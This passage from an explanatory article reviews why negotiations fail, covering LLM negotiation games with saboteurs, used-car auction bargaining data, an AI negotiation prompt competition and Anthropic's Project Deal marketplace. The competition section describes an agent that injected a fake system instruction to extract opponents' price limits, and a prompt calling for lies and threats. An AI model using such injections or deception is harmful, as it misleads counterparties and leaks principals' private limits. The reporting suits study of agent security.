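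The high deal rates of DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini are also hard to interpret because the same model played every role. Their hard bargainers rejected fewer acceptable offers, but their saboteurs may have been less effective too. When Sarker and colleagues mixed models, honest agents generally found a Grok saboteur harder to detect than a Gemini one.

The older six-party game was also tested without a saboteur. Adding one lowered GPT-4's success rate from 81% to 63%, or to 58% when the saboteur had a specific target. But the votes were automatic, so the saboteur could do harm only by talking, and the final deal had to satisfy all five other parties.

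### When trust scores help

After each game, agents rated their trust in each of the others from 0 to 1. They carried these scores, but not the transcripts, into the next game. Sarker and colleagues tried three scoring methods: counting instances of good and bad behaviour, filling in a fixed rubric, and letting the model choose its own criteria. By the fifth game, Gemini and Grok agents ranked the saboteur the least trustworthy party in 82.5% to 100% of assessments.

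Identifying the saboteur did not significantly raise the deal rate under any method when Gemini and Grok agents saw their trust scores without advice on using them. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, Grok's deal rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points over the baseline. The largest gain, from 45.5% to 68.5%, came in a second set of games with one hard bargainer instead of two. In the main set, the best result was a rise from 41.5% to 53.5%.

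The advice helped only when the scores were informative. Replacing them with a constant 0.5 lowered the deal rate in three of four comparisons, and replacing them with random scores did not change it significantly. But Grok's scores were already good enough without the advice. In the second set of games, when agents received both the advice and scores that earlier agents had formed without it, the deal rate was 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than with scores alone.

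Gemini often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok, but its deal rate improved less. The change wasn't significant in the main set, and the largest gain in the second set was 16 points. When a Gemini hard bargainer cast the deciding vote against a good deal, it had ignored or overridden its trust scores in 74% to 94% of cases, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok.

A hard bargainer that knows who the saboteur is should realise that its rejection will block the deal, but agents reasoned this way in only 0.8% of cases. Some instead concluded that the deal would fail however they voted.

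Trust scores could do harm. With reasoning off, Grok's deal rate fell from 66.5% to 41% when it used the rubric and the advice. The honest parties' average gain also fell by almost half, so avoiding bad deals can't fully explain the drop.

### Waiting for someone else to move

A group can also get stuck when each member waits for another to concede. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes such a deadlock among programmed agents, not language models. An agent using the MiCRO strategy ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and proposes them in that order. In a group, it makes a new offer only if every other agent has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise, it repeats an old one.

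Suppose that A and C have each made five different offers, B has made four, and all three must accept a deal.

1. A is ahead of B, so it repeats an old offer.
2. B could make a new offer, but it prefers A's offer to the next deal on its own list, so it accepts.
3. C rejects A's offer. C is also ahead of B, so it repeats an old offer of its own.

B's acceptance doesn't count as an offer, so B's total stays at four. A and C keep waiting for B to concede, although B has just conceded by accepting. This can continue until time runs out, even if a deal that suits everyone is only a few places further down their lists. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved the problem by counting the deals an agent has accepted as well as those it has proposed. B's total then rises to five, and A and C start making new offers again.

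It isn't clear whether language models get stuck in the same way. In the six-party game, when the agents didn't plan ahead, the company's proposals stopped improving for the group in the last rounds, and GPT-4's success rate was 28%, compared with 45% with planning. This resembles a deadlock, but the agents saw only the six most recent messages, so they may have stalled because they could no longer see what they had already tried.

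In an electricity-rationing scenario, Andric's DeepSeek agents with reasoning switched on reached no agreement in any of the 15 runs, even though they softened their positions in 93% of runs and never followed the same sequence of moves twice.

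## Real markets and open competitions

Data from real markets, unlike data from experiments, include at most people's offers, not their limits. Suppose a dealer's last offer for a car is $6,000 and the owner refuses it. If the dealer would have paid no more and the owner needed $7,000, nothing was lost. But if the dealer would have gone to $8,000 and both were bluffing, they may have missed a deal that would have benefited both. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* points out that nearly every academic study of real bargaining data avoids this problem by assuming that bargaining is efficient.

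### What an auction reveals about hidden limits

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) estimated the missing price limits for about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were car dealers. About half the cars came from other dealers and the rest from large owners such as banks and rental companies.

Before each auction, the seller sets a secret reserve price. If the highest bid reaches it, the car sells. Otherwise, the highest bidder can bargain with the seller, usually by phone, with that bid as the first offer. The seller can accept, quit or make a counteroffer, and the auction house passes offers back and forth until someone accepts or quits.

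Larsen estimates the buyers' limits from the bids. The auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder remains, so the price stops at about the second-highest bidder's limit. Suppose every auction has two bidders, and 75% of auctions for comparable cars stop below $7,000. Then at least one bidder has a limit below $7,000 in 75% of auctions, as would happen if half of all bidders had such a limit (1 − 0.5² = 0.75). Both limits would be below $7,000 in only 25% of auctions, so the winner's limit would be $7,000 or more in the other 75%. Larsen's calculation also accounts for differences in the cars and the number of bidders.

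The sellers' limits are harder to find because sellers often accept less than their secret reserve prices. In the dealers' sales, about 77,000 sellers accepted the highest bid at their first chance to respond. Their reserve prices averaged $7,132, but they accepted an average of $6,003. Treating reserve prices as true limits would misclassify most of these sales as false agreements.

Larsen instead looks at how sellers respond to the first offer. Suppose that at an offer of $6,000, 60% of sellers accept and 15% quit. In the other 25% of cases, the seller makes a counteroffer or the buyer leaves first. Sellers who accept must have limits of $6,000 or less, and those who quit must have higher limits. The rest could be in either group, so between 60% and 85% of sellers have limits of $6,000 or less. Repeating this at every price gives a range for the whole distribution of limits. In the real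 data, between 56% and 80% of sellers would accept $1,000 less than the car's characteristics predict.

This reasoning assumes that buyers' and sellers' limits are unrelated among cars of the same quality. If sellers with high limits tended to attract high bids, the sellers who received $6,000 offers would not be typical.

The reserve price can also be informative if we treat it as a choice from a menu, as Larsen and Zhang (2021) do in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*. Suppose a seller can choose between three reserve prices:

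| Reserve price | Chance of a sale | Average revenue per attempt, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | $5,550 |
| Medium | 80% | $5,000 |
| High | 70% | $4,400 |

Lowering the price from high to medium adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a sale and $600 to average revenue, or $6,000 per extra car sold. Lowering it from medium to low adds $5,500 per extra car. A seller who chooses the medium price therefore has a limit between $5,500 and $6,000.

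### How many good car deals fail

The table shows Larsen's estimates for dealers' cars that reached negotiation. Most figures are ranges because the sellers' limits are known only within a range.

| Procedure | Negotiations ending in a sale | Average gains per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| First best: every beneficial deal happens | 82–87% | $2,442–5,045 |
| Second best | 70–83% | $2,397–5,029 |
| Seller names one final price | 63–80% | $2,344–4,999 |
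| Buyer names one final price | 27–61% | $1,776–4,332 |
| Actual bargaining | 65% | $1,993–3,933 |

About 35% of negotiations failed, and in roughly half to two-thirds of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The impasse rate, meaning the share of all beneficial deals that were missed, was 21% to 26%. The failures left 17% to 23% of the possible gains unrealized, or 12% to 20% for cars sold by large owners.

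The dealers' missed deals look closer to a random sample of the beneficial deals than to the smallest of them. If dealers missed 21% of the beneficial deals and lost 17% of the gains, the average missed deal was worth about 80% as much as the average beneficial deal. That is a slight overestimate, because Larsen's loss figure includes an allowance for the cost of bargaining itself.

Hidden information explains very little of the loss. The second best falls short of the first best by only $9 to $59 per negotiation, because most sellers' limits are well below most buyers' limits. The second best can still miss a fair number of deals, but those deals would have produced only small gains. The standard textbook example, in which 16% of the gains are unavoidably lost, thus doesn't describe this market well.

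Larsen offers three possible explanations for the remaining loss. The dealers may have settled into one of the less efficient equilibria of their bargaining game. Alternating offers may be wasteful however people play. Or the second best may be an unrealistic target, since it requires everyone to know how limits are distributed and to understand that honest reporting is in their interest.

A much simpler procedure does nearly as well, which weakens the third explanation. If the seller named one final price, the pair would capture at least 96% of the possible gains, but the seller would have to choose that price well and stick to it after a refusal. The buyer's average gain would also fall from over $800 to between $474 and $649. The auction house would have little reason to push for the change, because it earns most of its revenue from fees on completed sales, and the number of sales might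 not rise.

The preceding auction probably made the bargaining more efficient, because it selected a buyer willing to pay a high price and set a minimum price. Larsen estimates that a randomly chosen buyer and seller would lose 39% to 45% of the possible gains. He extrapolated this range from auctions with very low prices, but it may be closer to what happens when two parties haggle without an auction first.

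All of these losses are measured relative to each side's next-best option. A dealer who could resell a car for $8,000, but expects to make $600 on a similar one next week, would pay at most $7,400 today. If bargaining became more efficient everywhere, next week's option would improve too, and the limits would change in a way Larsen's estimates don't cover.

### Better mediators and other markets

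Some failures in this market seem avoidable without changing the rules. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations in which an employee of a third-party company relayed offers by phone. The best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst, and they did it by helping people agree faster rather than by persuading those who disagreed to keep negotiating.

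There are few estimates from other markets to compare with these. Larsen cites a study of pirate ransom negotiations that found a 14% loss, using a model in which only one side had private information.

Online marketplaces could provide many more negotiations. Backus and colleagues collected the offers from 25 million negotiations on eBay, and Larsen's method for estimating sellers' limits needs only the first offer and the response to it. But researchers would need another way to estimate buyers' limits when no auction precedes the negotiation.

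### A competition to write the best negotiator

Open competitions between AI agents fall between laboratory experiments and real markets because the organisers choose the payoffs, but many different people decide how the agents behave. In Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues' (2025) *Advancing AI Negotiations*, participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and each agent then negotiated with every other. The final version of the study covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers, according to Liang and Xu. The detailed results below come from the first version, which had 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations.

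Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the agents differed only in their prompts. They negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract between a landlord and a tenant, and a job offer. The rental and job negotiations covered several issues. The standard instructions told every agent that it could walk away.

The observation counts in the published regressions imply that agents closed 68% of the chair negotiations and 69% of the multi-issue ones. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the stronger models failed about a fifth as often when a good deal existed.

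Judging by the scores, most of the multi-issue failures were probably missed deals. Pairs that agreed created about 4,300 points between them, with a standard deviation of only 87. Including the failed negotiations raises the standard deviation to about 1,520, which implies that a failed negotiation was worth roughly 3,300 points less than a deal. If every pair faced the same payoffs, the pairs that failed could have made similar deals.

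In the competition, differences in terms mattered far less than whether the agents agreed at all. But the small spread among the deals wouldn't reveal whether they all fell short of the best possible terms by a similar amount. Liu, Gu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in AgenticPay, where stronger models nearly always agreed but often on poor terms.

### Which prompts closed deals

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and competitiveness. Warmer agents closed more deals. In the published regressions, the predicted deal rate for the chair rises from about 55% at a warmth score of 0 to 73% at a score of 100. For the multi-issue negotiations, it rises from about 57% to 73%.

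Over the same range of scores, warm agents earned about 60 fewer points per multi-issue deal, out of roughly 1,800. But they failed to reach a deal less often, so they earned about 260 more points per negotiation when failures are included.

Dominance had no noticeable effect on the deal rate, which seems to conflict with Walsh's report in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. The results probably differ because many aggressive prompts were also cold. "The Art of the Deal", a prompt that called for lies and threats, scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Other agents often walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). "Therapist 2.0", which scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth, closed deals on good terms.

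Warmth itself may not have caused the higher deal rate. People who wrote friendly prompts may also have written them more carefully, or told their agents to be more flexible. One prompt with a warmth score of 0 simply told the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. Warmth also explained less than 1% of the variation in points. A better test would add friendly wording to some copies of the same prompt and leave the other copies unchanged.

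The overall winner, NegoMate, was prompted to analyse its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and reached agreement 81% of the time, one of the highest rates in the competition.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, tried to trick its opponents into revealing their limits. It sent a message disguised as a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its opening, middle and final offers and promising that the answer would stay hidden. Inject+Voss then used the answer to press for better terms. It claimed more value than any other agent, but its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. A company that gives its agent a true limit therefore risks revealing that limit to the other side.

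### A marketplace with real belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic ran four parallel versions of its Project Deal marketplace, with the same 69 employees and the same belongings for sale. Each employee had a budget of $100. Two of the markets used only Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The 186 deals that people carried out came from one of the Opus-only markets.

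In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. That is a large difference, since the average person took part in fewer than six deals per market. But it doesn't show that stronger models increased the total number of deals, because an Opus agent might have beaten a Haiku agent to the same item. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The real market, which used only Opus, produced slightly fewer than the average of about 199 in the other three.

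The price differences were transfers between buyers and sellers. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, a seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Anthropic's account gives completed deals, prices and survey answers, but not the number of good deals these agents missed. The interviews may not be enough to work that out, because they recorded the lowest prices people would accept for their belongings but not everything they might have bought. For example, a person who asked for a bicycle might also have paid $10 for a lamp that nobody mentioned.

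Comparing the four markets gives a rough idea of how many sellable items went unsold. Anthropic says that 161 items sold at least twice. Even if each sold in all four markets, they would account for only 644 of the 782 deals, so at least 138 other items must have sold exactly once. At least 299 items therefore sold in some market, but the markets averaged only about 196 deals each. On average, then, at least a third of these items went unsold in a given market. This assumes that each deal covered one item and that no item sold twice in the same market.

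Not all of those unsold items were missed gains. A person who wants one bicycle may buy a different one in each market, and someone who has spent their $100 can't buy anything else. Some of the sales may also have been mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, so the agents often had to guess what things were worth to the people they represented.

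People's impressions don't reveal these problems. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, although those with Haiku got worse prices. Participants also could not rate deals their agent failed to make.

### How much the instructions matter

Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold. The estimate was a rise of 5 percentage points, but working back from the reported significance level gives a plausible range from an 8-point fall to an 18-point rise. So this result doesn't contradict the competition, where the difference between very cold and very warm prompts was 16 to 18 points.

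Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model fixed, varied the people instructing it, and found that instructions matter. According to Liang and Xu, the outcomes reflected and even amplified the differences between those people. If that holds generally, a test with one carefully written prompt will understate how much failure rates vary in practice.

The choice of model matters too. Anthropic says its results on model strength are similar to those of Zhu and colleagues, who tested agents in consumer purchases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) concludes from that study that people who delegate their negotiating may need to use the best agent. This advice could help a buyer get a better price, but it gives little indication of whether more of the worthwhile deals would happen.

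### Agents already at work

Companies have begun to use negotiating agents on a large scale. Besides Walmart, MIT Sloan names Maersk and Vodafone as companies that use them for supplier deals. Liang and Xu add that Boeing and BP use automated procurement platforms, and that an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace. These examples don't show how often the agents miss a good deal.

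Even a company with complete records of its agent's negotiations wouldn't know how often the agent failed to reach a deal that both sides could have accepted. The company knows its own limit but not its suppliers' limits, so it can't tell a supplier who couldn't go lower from one who was bluffing. A count of signed contracts is even less informative because it leaves out the failed negotiations.

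Larsen's method suggests a way to estimate the missing limits. A company could have its agent vary its first offer at random among similar suppliers and record how many accept, quit or counter at each price. The acceptances and refusals would put bounds on the suppliers' limits, as they did for the car sellers. The offers need to be random because if the agent offered more to suppliers it expected to be expensive, their responses would no longer show what a typical supplier would accept.
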